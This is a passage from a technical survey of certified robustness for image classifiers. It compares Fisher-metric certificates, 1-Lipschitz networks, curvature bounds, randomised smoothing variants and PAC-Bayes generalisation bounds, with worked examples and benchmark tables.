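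AutoAttack is a much better test than a single PGD run, but it can still try only a tiny fraction of the possible changes to an image. Even if each of the 784 pixels in an MNIST image could only go up or down by exactly 0.15, there would be about 10²³⁶ combinations. Accuracy under attack is therefore an upper limit on the share of images that are safe. For partial isometry, an accuracy of 43.4% at a Euclidean size of 1.5 means that the network misclassifies at least 56.6% of the images, either unchanged or after a change of at most that size. Any of the remaining images could also have a harmful change that AutoAttack didn't find.

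## Which geometric results prove that a prediction cannot change?

Only a proof can rule out the harmful changes that an attack misses. In his 2024 thesis, Shi-Garrier reviewed the use of the Fisher metric against adversarial examples and concluded that "no provable guarantees were derived using information geometric tools". Most researchers had studied the metric and its eigenvalues at single inputs, he noted, while robustness concerns everything within a certain distance of an input. (The output provably stays constant along a kernel leaf, but no leaf contains a whole ball of inputs around an image.)

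The closest later work also provides no guarantee. *Measuring Model Robustness via Fisher Information* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) averages the top eigenvalue of the pullback Fisher metric over a dataset and reports that this average correlates strongly with vulnerability to attacks. But it starts from an approximation for small changes, and an average of values at single inputs can't guarantee that the prediction stays the same within a given radius of any of them. *Structured Confidence Perturbation via Fisher Geometry for Adversarial Training* (2026) uses the top eigenvectors to generate images for adversarial training, which improves robustness but doesn't prove it.

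*Geometric Calibration and Neutral Zones for Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Class Classification* (2025) gives each class a score that depends on the Fisher–Rao distance between the network's output and complete certainty in that class. It proves that if two outputs are close in Fisher–Rao distance, their scores are close too. A guarantee for an image would also require a limit on how far a change in the image can move the output.

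### Bounding the metric over a whole ball

That limit follows from a bound on the pullback Fisher metric. Suppose the square root of the metric's largest eigenvalue is at most L at every input within Euclidean distance r of an image x. The straight line from x to any altered image in this ball stays inside the ball, so each tiny step of length ds along it moves the output by a Fisher length of at most L ds. The whole line is at most r long, so the output's path has Fisher length at most Lr, and the Fisher–Rao distance between the two outputs is therefore also at most Lr.

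Let δ again be the Fisher–Rao distance from the output at x to the nearest change of predicted class. If Lr is less than δ, no input change of length r or less can alter the prediction. The certified radius is therefore δ/L, as long as L is valid throughout a ball of that radius around x. This also works for ReLU networks, even though the metric is undefined at the folds, because the output is continuous there and L only needs to hold on both sides of each fold.

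It remains to find δ. Fisher–Rao distances correspond to arcs of great circles on the sphere of square-root probabilities, a fact that *The Fisher-Rao Loss for Learning under Label Noise* (2022) uses to define a training loss. Let p₁ and p₂ be the highest and second-highest probabilities. The prediction changes where they become equal. On the sphere, these points form a great circle (or its higher-dimensional equivalent), and the sine of the angle between the output and that circle is (√p₁ − √p₂)/√2. The Fisher–Rao distance is twice the angle, so

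δ = 2 arcsin((√p₁ − √p₂)/√2).

The other classes have lower probabilities, so their decision boundaries are no closer. The distance is 0 when the top two classes are tied and approaches π/2 (about 1.57) as the network becomes certain.

In the logistic network with weights (3, 4), δ is 0.927 where p = 0.9. The first-order condition behind partial isometry gave a radius of 0.618 there, although the boundary is 0.439 away, because it used only the eigenvalue at that point. The eigenvalue never exceeds 6.25, so we can use L = √6.25 = 2.5. This gives a radius of 0.371, which is valid but about 16% shorter than the distance to the boundary.

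Here are the radii at three levels of confidence:

| Probability of predicted class | Metric at the point only (invalid) | Fisher certificate | True distance to boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.618 | 0.371 | 0.439 |
| 0.99 | 2.75 | 0.548 | 0.919 |
| 0.999 | 9.54 | 0.603 | 1.381 |

The invalid radius gets worse as the network becomes more confident, because the output becomes so flat that the metric almost vanishes. The Fisher certificate remains valid but becomes very conservative. Since δ can't exceed 1.57, the certificate can't exceed 0.63 in this network, however far the input is from the boundary.

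### Why the logit margin gives a larger radius

The logit margin is the highest logit minus the second-highest. In the logistic network, the margin is 2.197 where p = 0.9 and can't fall faster than 5 per unit of distance, so it takes a distance of at least 2.197/5 = 0.439 to reach zero. This calculation gives the true distance without using information geometry.

In a deep network, the margin's slope varies. A Lipschitz constant K for the logits means that a step of Euclidean length r changes the list of logits by a Euclidean length of at most Kr. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial on networks with known Lipschitz constants, give the certified radius for a margin M as

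M/(K√2).

The √2 allows for the worst case, in which the highest logit falls while its rival rises by the same amount.

If we know only K about the network, the Fisher certificate never gives a larger radius than this. The argument has three steps.

1. For a change v in the logits, the squared Fisher length vᵀG_pv is the weighted variance of the entries of v. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) uses this to give a short proof that the top eigenvalue of G_p is at most ½. Two entries of a vector of length 1 differ by at most √2, and the variance of numbers within a range of width √2 is at most (√2)²/4 = ½.
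2. Pulling the metric back to the input multiplies its top eigenvalue by at most K². So L can be K/√2, and the Fisher certificate becomes δ√2/K.
3. To make the top two classes tie, one can lower the first logit by M/2 and raise the second by M/2. This is a step of Euclidean length M/√2 in the space of logits. By the first step, its Fisher length is at most M/√2 × 1/√2 = M/2. Since δ is the shortest distance to a tie, δ is at most M/2.

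Since δ ≤ M/2, the radius δ√2/K is at most M/(K√2), the logit-margin radius. The two radii are equal only when both are zero. We can check this on the logistic network by writing its logits as z/2 and −z/2. K is then 5/√2, or about 3.54, and the two formulas again give 0.371 and 0.439.

*Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz* (Nair, 2025) proves that ½ is the smallest valid limit. Nair notes that many papers had assumed 1, which is safe but makes the radius smaller than necessary, and that one had reported ¼, which is too small and makes the radius too large.

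Zhang and colleagues make a similar mistake in a theorem that limits the top eigenvalue of the pullback metric. They use the largest value of pₖ(1 − pₖ), but the correct limit is twice that. With two equally likely classes, their formula gives ¼ instead of ½. Their list of limits for individual layers does include the factor of 2. In the logistic network, L could be 1.77 under the theorem, and the "certified" radius would be 0.525, which is past the decision boundary.

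### When could a local bound do better?

A direct bound on the pullback metric, without using K, would change the comparison. The metric shrinks where the network is confident, so a steep slope in the logits matters less there.

Take a network with one input x and two classes, whose logit difference is

z = 6.4 − 2x + 18 max(0, 0.2 − x).

At x = 0, z is 10. It falls at a rate of 20 until x = 0.2 and at a rate of 2 after that, so the prediction changes at x = 3.2. A logit-margin certificate based on the steepest slope gives a radius of 10/20 = 0.5. But where the slope is 20, the first class has a probability above 0.997, and the square root of the metric's eigenvalue never exceeds 1. Since δ is 1.557, the Fisher certificate gives a radius of 1.557/1 = 1.557, about three times the logit-margin radius.

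We could do even better by finding a separate limit for each distance from x and adding up the limits. This would give the full 3.2 in this network and raise the Fisher certificate from 0.371 to 0.439 in the logistic network.

These examples are easy because they have simple formulas. In a deep network, proving that the probabilities stay near 0 or 1 throughout a ball requires bounds on the logits in that ball, and those bounds may already prove that the prediction can't change. Multiplying the largest possible eigenvalue of G_p by a bound on the Jacobian avoids the need for logit bounds, but it brings back the factor of ½ and the resulting disadvantage against the logit margin. A useful Fisher certificate would need a method that bounds the whole product JᵀG_pJ at once and takes less computation than ordinary verification.

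With two classes, the Fisher certificate is an ordinary Lipschitz certificate for a rescaled score, 2 arcsin √p. Randomised smoothing uses a different rescaling, based on the normal distribution, and in practice its guarantees hold only with high probability. *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (2026) derives certified radii for this method.

### Building a network with a known Lipschitz constant

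The logit-margin certificate requires a reliable value for K. Finding the exact K of a trained network is hard, but an upper limit is easy to compute. A linear layer stretches vectors by at most the largest singular value of its weight matrix, and ReLU doesn't stretch them at all. Multiplying the limits for all layers gives a limit for the network.

This product is often far too large. Suppose one layer doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, and the next layer does the opposite. Together they change nothing, so their true constant is 1, but the product of their separate constants is 4. For ten such pairs, the product is about a million. A certified radius based on it would be correct but about a million times too small.

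Researchers avoid this by building 1-Lipschitz networks, in which no layer stretches any vector. They usually make the weight matrices orthogonal, which means that multiplying by them preserves all lengths, as a rotation does. The limits for the linear layers are then exact. Brau and colleagues describe three ways of keeping the matrices orthogonal during training:

- A penalty on the difference between WᵀW and the identity matrix, for each weight matrix W. This only brings W close to orthogonal, so it doesn't strictly guarantee the constant.
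- A formula that produces an orthogonal matrix from any set of freely chosen parameters. One example is the matrix exponential of θ − θᵀ. For a 2 × 2 matrix θ, the result is always a rotation, and training only changes its angle.
- A training step that moves along the curved space of orthogonal matrices. The program removes the part of the gradient that points out of this space and then follows a geodesic, or an approximation to one.

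The third method uses actual Riemannian geometry to get a guarantee, but on the space of weights instead of the space of inputs or probabilities.

Even with orthogonal weights, a network whose logits are nearly equal is certified only against tiny changes, so the training loss has to reward a large margin. For a 1-Lipschitz network and a desired radius ε, one common choice is max(0, √2 ε − M), where M is now the correct class's logit minus the highest other logit. This loss is zero once the image is correctly classified and certified at ε.

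A large margin also guarantees little unless the network's Lipschitz constant is known. In an example by Brau and colleagues, an ordinary network classifies a small photograph with a margin of 10.2, but the margin falls to zero within a distance of about 0.07. A 1-Lipschitz network has a certified radius of about 0.24 for the same photograph.

The certificate takes one forward pass, because the margin comes from logits the network already computes. Exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. The certificate also works for outputs other than a single class. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) applies it to networks that label every pixel of an image, and attacks the networks to test how tight the limits are.

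Transformers are hard to certify because their attention layers multiply the input by functions of itself, so the slope can grow without limit as the input grows, as it does for x². Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certified radii comparable to those of convolutional networks. Zhang and colleagues give a formula for bounding a transformer's Jacobian, but it omits the weights that determine how much attention each token receives. Increasing these weights can make the network more sensitive without changing the formula's value, so the formula isn't a guaranteed upper bound.

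### How much can these networks certify?

Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a network classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least a given size. Unlike accuracy under attack, it is a lower bound on the share of images that are safe.

In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) report some of the highest certified accuracies so far for 1-Lipschitz networks. They train orthogonal matrices directly, by the third method above. To combine information from neighbouring pixels, they shift parts of the image's features sideways or up and down instead of using convolutions. They prove that, for a single channel whose edges wrap around, a shift (possibly with a change of sign) is the only convolution that preserves all lengths.

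This table compares LipNeXt with BRONet, a strong convolutional network from 2025. For CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, both networks had extra training images from a generative model.

| Images | Network | Clean accuracy | Certified at 0.14 | Certified at 0.28 | Certified at 0.42 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | BRONet | 87.2% | 78.3% | 67.4% | 54.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | LipNeXt | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |
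| CIFAR-100 | BRONet | 61.6% | 49.1% | 37.7% | 27.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | LipNeXt | 63.6% | 55.2% | 39.2% | 28.3% |
| Tiny-ImageNet (200 classes) | BRONet | 41.2% | 29.0% | 19.0% | 12.1% |
| Tiny-ImageNet (200 classes) | LipNeXt | 45.5% | 35.0% | 25.9% | 18.0% |

LipNeXt's clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 is about the same as that of the ordinary network in Shi-Garrier's comparison, so a network can now have a guarantee without losing much accuracy on easy data. But the LipNeXt network in those rows has 512 million parameters, against 68 million for BRONet. Scaling up has improved clean accuracy more than certified accuracy, which rose by only between one and two points at the two larger radii.

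On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, the best LipNeXt network has about two billion parameters and reaches 57.0% clean accuracy and 41.2% certified accuracy at a radius of 0.14. Hu and colleagues describe this as a 3% improvement, which is true compared with the BRONet trained without generated images. The BRONet trained with them reached 40.7% with 86 million parameters, though LipNeXt used no generated images here. For a radius of 1, Hu and colleagues trained a separate network, which reached 41.0% clean and 22.4% certified accuracy. The earlier network in their comparison reached 14.2% certified accuracy, but it was about forty times smaller.

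More training data also raises certified accuracy, but with diminishing returns. Brau and colleagues cite a measurement on CIFAR-10 in which each doubling of the training set added about 5%.

These radii are very small. A Euclidean radius of 0.14 on the Airbus classifier's grey images would allow 1,296 of the 50,176 pixels to change by one grey level out of 255, or a single pixel by 36 levels. A radius of 1 would allow one pixel to go from black to white. Such radii cover some sensor noise, but fog or a wet runway changes far more of the picture.

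### Limiting the curvature instead of the slope

A Lipschitz certificate assumes the margin could fall at its fastest possible rate all the way from the image to the boundary. But the margin's actual slope at the image is easy to compute. *Second-Order Provable Defenses against Adversarial Attacks* (Singla and Feizi, 2020) starts from that slope and bounds how fast it can change.

Let f be the predicted class's logit minus the logit of one rival, and let g be the length of its gradient at the image. The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives. If all its eigenvalues lie between −B and B everywhere, then after a step of length r, f is at least

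f(x) − gr − ½Br².

The prediction can't change to the rival while this quantity is positive. For example, if f(x) = 2, g = 1 and B = 2, the slope alone gives an estimated radius of 2, but the certified radius is 1. If B is zero, as in the logistic network, the estimate from the slope is exact, and the formula gives a radius of 0.439.

This curvature is a property of the logits as functions of the pixels, not the Riemann curvature of the pullback Fisher metric.

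Singla and Feizi find the radius with a sharper method. They minimise

½‖x′ − x‖² + ηf(x′)

over all altered images x′, for a fixed number η. On the decision boundary f is zero, so the expression equals half the squared distance from x. The minimum over all images can't be larger than that, so it gives a lower limit on the distance to the boundary. As long as η is between −1/B and 1/B, the squared distance curves upwards enough to cancel any downward curve in ηf. The problem then has no false minima, and a computer can solve it reliably. The program chooses the η that gives the best limit. If the minimum lies exactly on the boundary, it is the closest possible adversarial example for that rival, and the certificate is exact.

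They also need to compute B. In a network with one hidden layer, only the second derivatives of the activation function depend on the input, and for smooth functions such as the sigmoid these derivatives have known bounds. For deeper networks, they sum one term per layer, each containing products of the weight matrices' sizes. The resulting bound holds for all inputs but grows quickly with depth, like the product in the Lipschitz case. ReLU networks have no second derivatives at their folds, so the method doesn't apply directly, though Singla and Feizi found a substitute for the two-layer case.

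Adding B to the training loss as a penalty keeps it small. These are the average certified radii for sigmoid networks on 150 correctly classified MNIST images:

| Layers | Radius, ordinary training | Radius, curvature penalty | Clean accuracy, ordinary | Clean accuracy, penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.485 | 0.847 | 98.4% | 98.1% |
| 3 | 0.069 | 1.078 | 98.4% | 97.7% |
| 4 | 0.005 | 1.053 | 98.4% | 97.4% |

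The certified radius shrinks nearly to zero by the fourth layer without the penalty, but stays around 1 with it. The penalty lowers the networks' clean accuracy by at most one point.

Singla and Feizi then combined the penalty with adversarial training. At a radius of 1.58, their two-layer network had a certified accuracy of 69.8% and a clean accuracy of 98.7%. Networks trained with two competing certified methods had certified accuracies of about 45% and lower clean accuracies. On the same dataset, AutoAttack reduced the partial isometry network's accuracy to 43.4% with smaller perturbations of size 1.5. So a method designed around a proof can guarantee higher accuracy than a network trained with a geometric penalty achieves under attack.

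The accuracies reported in this comparison may be somewhat too high. Singla and Feizi check only the rival with the second-highest logit unless they state otherwise, but a class with a lower logit can be closer, as in the earlier example with classes A, B and C. A full certificate would have to take the smallest radius over all rivals. The results also come from shallow, fully connected networks, and the main comparison leaves out CIFAR-10 because such networks perform poorly on it.

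Their experiments also tested curvature limits that hold only near each image. For an ordinary two-layer network, these local limits raised the average radius from 0.50 to 0.58. For a network trained with the curvature penalty, they raised it by about 2%, from 1.57 to 1.60. In deeper networks, the straightforward local method brought no significant improvement. A local Fisher certificate might well face the same difficulty, because it would also have to track how slopes and activations vary together through many layers.

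### Can the program be trusted?

Theorems about Lipschitz constants assume exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers. Brau and colleagues report that Tobler and colleagues formally verified a program for computing certificates and found flaws in a widely cited earlier program. In one demonstration, the flawed program certified a model on 98.42% of MNIST test images at a radius of 1.58, although attacks found many changes within that distance that altered the model's prediction.

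Power iteration, which Zhao and colleagues used to find the most sensitive direction, is a common source of error. It approaches the largest singular value from below, so stopping early gives too small a value. This is harmless for an attack, since the direction is still useful, but dangerous for a certificate, because dividing by too small a constant makes the radius too large. The two methods that Zhang and colleagues use to estimate the Fisher metric's top eigenvalue on large models also err on the low side, so neither could supply L without a correction. Other methods approach the singular value from above, so they err on the safe side.

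LipNeXt speeds up training by using low-precision numbers and cutting off the matrix exponential after a few terms, and it restores orthogonality only once per pass through the training data. If small errors left each of 32 layers with a constant of 1.002 instead of 1, the network's constant could be as high as 1.07, and the program would overstate every radius by up to 7%. Computing a rigorous upper limit on the constant of each finished weight matrix, and allowing for rounding in the forward pass, could prevent this.

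## Which geometric results hold with high probability?

The meaning of a 99.9% confidence guarantee for a runway classifier depends on what is random. If a computer adds random noise to one image and counts the network's answers, the remaining 0.1% is the chance that the noise was unrepresentative. If the guarantee is about the network's average error, the 0.1% is the chance that its training images were an unlucky sample. If it is about the system's next output, the 0.1% is the share of future images on which the system may be wrong.

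### Voting over noisy copies

Randomised smoothing makes a new classifier out of an existing one by taking a vote. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved the largest radius that anyone can certify for Gaussian noise from the result of the vote alone:

1. Add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel and let the original network classify the noisy image.
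2. Repeat this many times. The smoothed classifier's prediction is the most frequent class, whose probability is p_A.
3. No change to the image of Euclidean length less than σΦ⁻¹(p_A) can alter that prediction.

A share p of the standard normal distribution lies below Φ⁻¹(p). For example, Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.33, so σ = 0.5 and p_A = 0.99 give a certified radius of 1.16.

The proof is based on the classifier that is easiest to fool among all those that choose class A for 99% of the noisy copies of x. This classifier divides the input space with a flat boundary perpendicular to the change δ, and its probability for A at x + δ is Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ). That probability is 63% for a change of length 1 and falls to 50% at length 1.16. Every other classifier in the group does at least as well, so the theorem holds whatever the network's weights or architecture. The radius is exact for a network whose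 boundary is flat. In the earlier logistic network, where the boundary is 0.439 away, 81% of the noisy copies keep their class and the formula gives a radius of 0.439.

The noise is much larger than the changes it protects against. On the Airbus classifier's 50,176-pixel images, noise with σ = 0.5 has a typical length of 112, about a hundred times the certified radius. Developers therefore have to train the original network on noisy images or use a second network to remove the noise before classification. The certificate also covers only the smoothed classifier, so the aircraft would have to carry out the vote in flight.

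Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a deep network. Cohen and colleagues use 100 noisy copies to guess the winning class and 100,000 new ones to find a lower limit on p_A that holds with 99.9% confidence. If 99,000 of the new copies agree, using this limit reduces the radius by less than 0.02. Certifying one ImageNet photograph took 110 seconds, while a prediction from 100 copies took 0.15 seconds. With so few copies, however, the classifier abstained on 12% of the photographs because the vote was too close. An attacker can also cause abstentions by bringing the vote close to a tie, even within the certified radius.

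Hu and colleagues, who developed the deterministic LipNeXt networks, object that even a 0.1% rate of false certificates is too high for security-critical uses, and that lowering it requires many more noisy copies. The claim about copies seems too pessimistic. If all 100,000 copies agree, the radius is 3.81σ at a failure probability of 0.1%, and the same copies give 3.53σ at one in a billion. Getting a much larger radius is harder, because each further increase in σΦ⁻¹(p_A) requires p_A to be closer to 1. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports almost tenfold faster certification by passing the noise through a local linear approximation of the network. Such an approximation needs an error bound before it can support a guarantee about the network itself.

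### The geometry is in the noise

Smoothing replaces an image x with a Gaussian distribution centred on x. The KL divergence between two such distributions is ‖x − x′‖²/(2σ²). Since the squared Fisher length of a small change is twice its KL divergence, a small step v has Fisher length ‖v‖/σ. This is the same at every centre, so the shortest path is straight and the Fisher–Rao distance is

‖x − x′‖/σ.

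(This keeps σ fixed along the path. Letting it vary would make the distance slightly shorter.)

The theorem of Cohen and colleagues therefore certifies every image within a Fisher–Rao distance of Φ⁻¹(p_A). The metric describes how easily one can tell two noisy images apart, and it is the same for every network. The network affects the radius only through p_A.

Smoothing also bounds the pullback Fisher metric, which is hard to do for an ordinary deep network. Classifying a noisy image can't add information about where the noise was centred, so it can't increase any Fisher length. The top eigenvalue of the smoothed classifier's pullback metric is therefore at most 1/σ² at every input. The earlier Fisher certificate, δ/L, is valid with L = 1/σ, and for p_A = 0.99 and σ = 0.5 it gives a radius of 0.69. This is smaller than 1.16 because reducing a noisy image to a single class always loses some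 Fisher length, and the bound doesn't account for this loss.

Other measures of difference give other radii. The total variation distance, for example, is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images* (2020) proves that the prediction stays the same if the lead of the top class is more than twice this distance. Here are the radii for σ = 0.5 and a vote of 99% to 1%:

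| Basis of the certificate | Certified radius |
|---|---|
| Worst-case classifier | 1.16 |
| KL divergence | 0.90 |
| Fisher–Rao distance | 0.69 |
| Total variation distance | 0.66 |

The KL divergence and the total variation distance are both f-divergences, which compare two distributions through the ratio of their probabilities. *CRFL* (2021) describes how Dvijotham and colleagues use convex optimisation to certify a prediction against every distribution within a given f-divergence of the original noise. The paper applies this idea to noise on a network's weights.

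Certificates based on f-divergences are more flexible than those that require finding the worst-case classifier, which is easy for Gaussian noise but may be intractable for more complicated randomisation. *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (2026) considers attackers who alter the training data as well as the input. In this setting, the worst-case approach would need a new derivation by hand for each combination of noise and attack, so the paper uses f-divergences to construct the certificates automatically.

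Geometry can also show why a plausible certificate is wrong, such as one that counts votes only after discarding the noisy copies on which the network has low confidence. *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* gives a one-dimensional example with σ = 1, in which the filter keeps only values below −1 or above 1. For an input of −0.1, 58% of the remaining votes are for the left class, and the usual formula gives a radius of 0.19, even though the decision boundary at 0 is only 0.1 away.

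The Fisher metric of the filtered noise is its covariance divided by σ⁴. Near zero, the remaining values have a variance of about 2.5 instead of 1, so the squared Fisher length of a step is about 2.5 times as large as the formula assumes. The safe remedy is to count discarded copies in the total but not as votes for any class, which gives the correct radius of 0.1 here. A divergence certificate may give a larger radius if there is a proven upper limit on the covariance. In the paper's test with a learned image classifier, the divergence certificate certified more images than the counting remedy. The paper also reports that, with a filter released by others, some predictions changed inside the supposedly certified radii.

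### Shaping the noise to the data

Equal noise on every pixel seems wasteful if some pixels matter much less than others. *Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization* (Hong, Kundu et al., 2025) extends the smoothing theorem to noise whose size varies by direction. For Gaussian noise with covariance matrix C, the Fisher–Rao distance becomes √(δᵀC⁻¹δ), and the certified region is an ellipsoid.

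*ANCER* (Eiras, Alfarra and colleagues, 2021) proposes comparing certified regions, such as ellipsoids and balls, by volume. This is reasonable for random perturbations, but it can hide a loss of protection in the worst direction. For example, with two inputs, standard deviations of 0.25 and 1, and p_A = 0.99, the certified ellipse extends 0.58 in one direction and 2.33 in the other. It has the same area as the circle of radius 1.16 certified with σ = 0.5, but an attacker who can choose any direction can leave the ellipse with a perturbation just over 0.58.

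Labarbarie, Hajri and Arnaudon (2022), in *Riemannian data-dependent randomized smoothing for neural networks certification*, also allow the ellipsoid to rotate. ANCER's ellipsoids must align with the pixel axes, so rotating the data can make its certificates worse. Their method searches all covariance matrices for one that gives a large certified region, moving along geodesics of the Fisher metric on these matrices. At a matrix Y, the inner product of two small changes A and B is tr(Y⁻¹AY⁻¹B), where tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. Under this metric, doubling a variance is a step of the same length whether the variance is large or small.

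On MNIST, Labarbarie and colleagues' method certified more images than ANCER and an earlier method for almost all region sizes, and its advantage grew for large regions. With σ = 0.12 in training, it was slightly worse than ANCER for small regions. The guarantee comes from the smoothing theorem. The Fisher metric only guides the search, and they suggest trying other metrics in its place. The paper's formula for the ellipsoid radius omits a necessary factor of ½, and if the code omits it too, the computed radii are twice as large as they should be. The method is also slow, and for the Airbus classifier each covariance matrix would have 2.5 billion entries.

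A more fundamental problem arises when each image gets its own noise. The smoothing theorem compares the votes at x and x + δ under the same noise, but a deployed system receives only the altered image and would choose the noise for that image. Hong and colleagues' proof avoids the problem by applying the noise chosen for the clean image to the altered one as well. They report improvements of up to 182.6% in certified accuracy, and their best method chose noise separately for each image. But those certificates apply to a classifier that has access to the clean image, which a runway camera can't provide. Labarbarie and colleagues acknowledge that their method also defines a separate classifier for each input.

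*Intriguing Properties of Input-dependent Randomized Smoothing* (Súkeník, Kuvshinov and Günnemann, 2021) shows how much the noise level can vary between images without invalidating the certificate. If the noise levels at two images differ, the worst-case classifier's boundary is a sphere instead of a plane. In high dimensions, Gaussian noise almost always has a length close to σ√N, where σ is the noise level and N is the input dimension, so a sphere can separate noise at two levels that differ only slightly.

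For p_A = 0.999, nothing can be certified between the two images, however close they are, unless the smaller noise level is at least 95.3% of the larger on CIFAR-10 and 99.4% on ImageNet. The formula gives 98.8% for the Airbus classifier. The required ratio rises with N because changing σ by a small fraction t adds a length of t√(2N) in the Fisher metric. With 50,176 pixels, a 1% change has length 3.2, which exceeds the total distance the certificate allows, Φ⁻¹(0.999) ≈ 3.1.

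This also makes it hard to use noise that follows the data manifold. *Staying on the Manifold* (Jacobsen, Gegenfurtner and Arvanitidis, 2025) projects noise onto the manifold's tangent space and then moves along a geodesic. Training with this noise improved generalisation on highly curved manifolds, but the noise depends on the input, so the ordinary smoothing theorem wouldn't cover it.

One solution is to keep the noise level constant in a neighbourhood of each image. *Data-Dependent Randomized Smoothing* (2020) reported higher certified accuracy from choosing a noise level for each image. Such schemes can preserve the guarantee by storing the regions already certified, but their outputs then depend on the order in which images arrive. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) discusses this drawback.

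*Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) avoids this by smoothing the choice of noise level as well. One smoothed network chooses a noise level from a short list, and a second uses that noise to classify the image. Each has its own certified radius. The final prediction is certified within the smaller of the two radii, and the probability that this certificate fails is at most the sum of the two failure probabilities. Sun and colleagues also formalised their proofs in Lean, a program that checks each step.

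These are the certified accuracies on ImageNet. Multiscale is an earlier method that tries several noise levels in turn:

| Method | Radius 0 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 1.5 | Radius 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same noise for all, σ = 0.5 | 74.4% | 64.4% | 52.4% | 34.8% | 0% |
| Same noise for all, σ = 1.0 | 56.0% | 47.8% | 37.4% | 29.4% | 24.0% |
| Multiscale | 75.0% | 55.8% | 41.0% | 30.8% | 25.2% |
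| Dual smoothing | 74.0% | 60.6% | 48.0% | 33.6% | 17.0% |

Dual smoothing clearly improves on Multiscale at the middle radii. But the simplest method, which uses σ = 0.5 for every image, is better than dual smoothing up to a radius of 1.5. Its certified accuracy drops to zero at 2.0 because 10,000 noisy copies are too few to certify a radius that large at that noise level. Adaptive noise therefore makes sense mainly when someone needs one system for both small and large radii.

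Smoothing still certifies a much larger share of large photographs than deterministic methods do. On ImageNet, smoothing with σ = 0.5 certified 52.4% of images, compared with 22.4% for the LipNeXt network trained for a radius of 1. But a radius of 1 is a very small change to an image.

### Does weight geometry guarantee accuracy on new data?

A robust prediction can still be wrong. A generalisation bound limits a network's average error on new data from the same source as its training data, and it holds with high probability over the choice of training examples. These bounds often depend on the size of the weights, but Euclidean size is misleading. For example, the network w₂ max(0, w₁x) gives identical outputs with weights (1, 1) and (10, 0.1), but their squared Euclidean sizes are 2 and about 100.

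Liang and colleagues proposed the Fisher–Rao norm in 2017 to solve this problem. Its square is wᵀFw, where w is the vector of weights and F is the average Fisher matrix with respect to them. In a ReLU network without bias terms, increasing every weight by a small fraction t changes the logits by Lt times their values, where L here is the number of layers. For a softmax classifier, the squared norm is therefore L² times the variance of the logits under the predicted probabilities, averaged over inputs. The norm is the same for any two weight settings that give the same outputs.

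The norm alone can't guarantee accuracy in such a classifier, though. Multiplying the last layer's weights by a large number makes the network more confident and pushes the norm towards zero without changing any predicted class. A network that is wrong half the time can therefore have as small a norm as one that is always right. Liang and colleagues found in experiments that the norm was related to generalisation, but they proved their bound only for networks made of linear layers.

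PAC-Bayes bounds are more useful for deep networks. They apply to a network whose weights are drawn at random from a distribution Q each time it makes a prediction. Someone first chooses another distribution, P, without looking at the training data. With probability at least 1 − η over the draw of n independent training examples,

true error ≤ training error + √((KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/η)) / (2n)).

Both errors are averages over the random weights. The bound holds for every Q at once, so one can choose Q after training.

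The Fisher metric helps in choosing Q. Q can have wide noise in directions where changing the weights hardly affects the output, which keeps it close to P. Suppose P is Gaussian with variance s² in every direction. Along an eigenvector of F with eigenvalue λ, a natural choice for Q has variance s²/(1 + ns²λ). With 60,000 training examples and s = 0.1, the change in variance adds 2.7 to the KL divergence for λ = 1, but only about 10⁻⁷ for λ = 10⁻⁶. A million directions with λ = 10⁻⁶ would add only about 0.1. The distance between the centres of P and Q adds a further term. An inaccurate estimate of F can make the bound worse, but not invalid.

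The bounds are usually too loose to certify a network. If the training error is 2%, the KL divergence is 5,000 and η is 5%, the formula gives a bound of 22%. In 2017, Dziugaite and Roy obtained bounds of 16% to 22% on a two-class version of MNIST, for networks whose test error was about 3%. Most earlier bounds for such networks exceeded 100%. Later researchers used part of the data to choose P and brought the bounds on MNIST down to a few per cent.

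Testing the finished network on new images gives a better bound with less effort. If it misclassifies 2% of 10,000 new images, its true error is below about 2.3% with 95% confidence. Neither approach comes close to the assurance aviation needs. Even with no training errors and a KL divergence of zero, the sharpest common PAC-Bayes bound would require about 15 billion independent examples to show an error rate below one in a billion.

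Neither result protects against deliberate changes to an image. Puechmorel's generalised pullback bundle also includes the weights, but it comes without a theorem about predictions. *Reconcile Certified Robustness and Accuracy for DNN-based Smoothed Majority Vote Classifier* (2025) certifies the vote more directly, by adding noise to the weights and the input together and using a divergence between the resulting joint distributions.

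### Uncertainty estimates without a guarantee

The Laplace approximation uses almost the same Gaussian distribution over the weights, but to describe which weights are plausible given the training data. It then averages the predictions of networks drawn from that distribution. If the networks disagree about an image, the system reports high uncertainty.

A Gaussian distribution fits poorly when the plausible weights lie along a curve. In the network w₂ max(0, w₁x), all positive weights with w₁w₂ = 1 give the same output. Moving from (1, 1) in the direction (1, −1) leaves the output unchanged to first order, so the Gaussian can be wide in that direction. But adding (1, −1) to the weights gives (2, 0), where the output is always zero.

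Riemannian Laplace approximations replace these straight steps with geodesics. They draw each geodesic's initial direction and length from the Gaussian distribution, and use a metric meant to keep the path among plausible weights. *Riemannian Laplace Approximation with the Fisher Metric* shows that an earlier metric makes the resulting distribution too narrow and leaves it biased even with unlimited data. It derives two alternatives that become exact in that limit.

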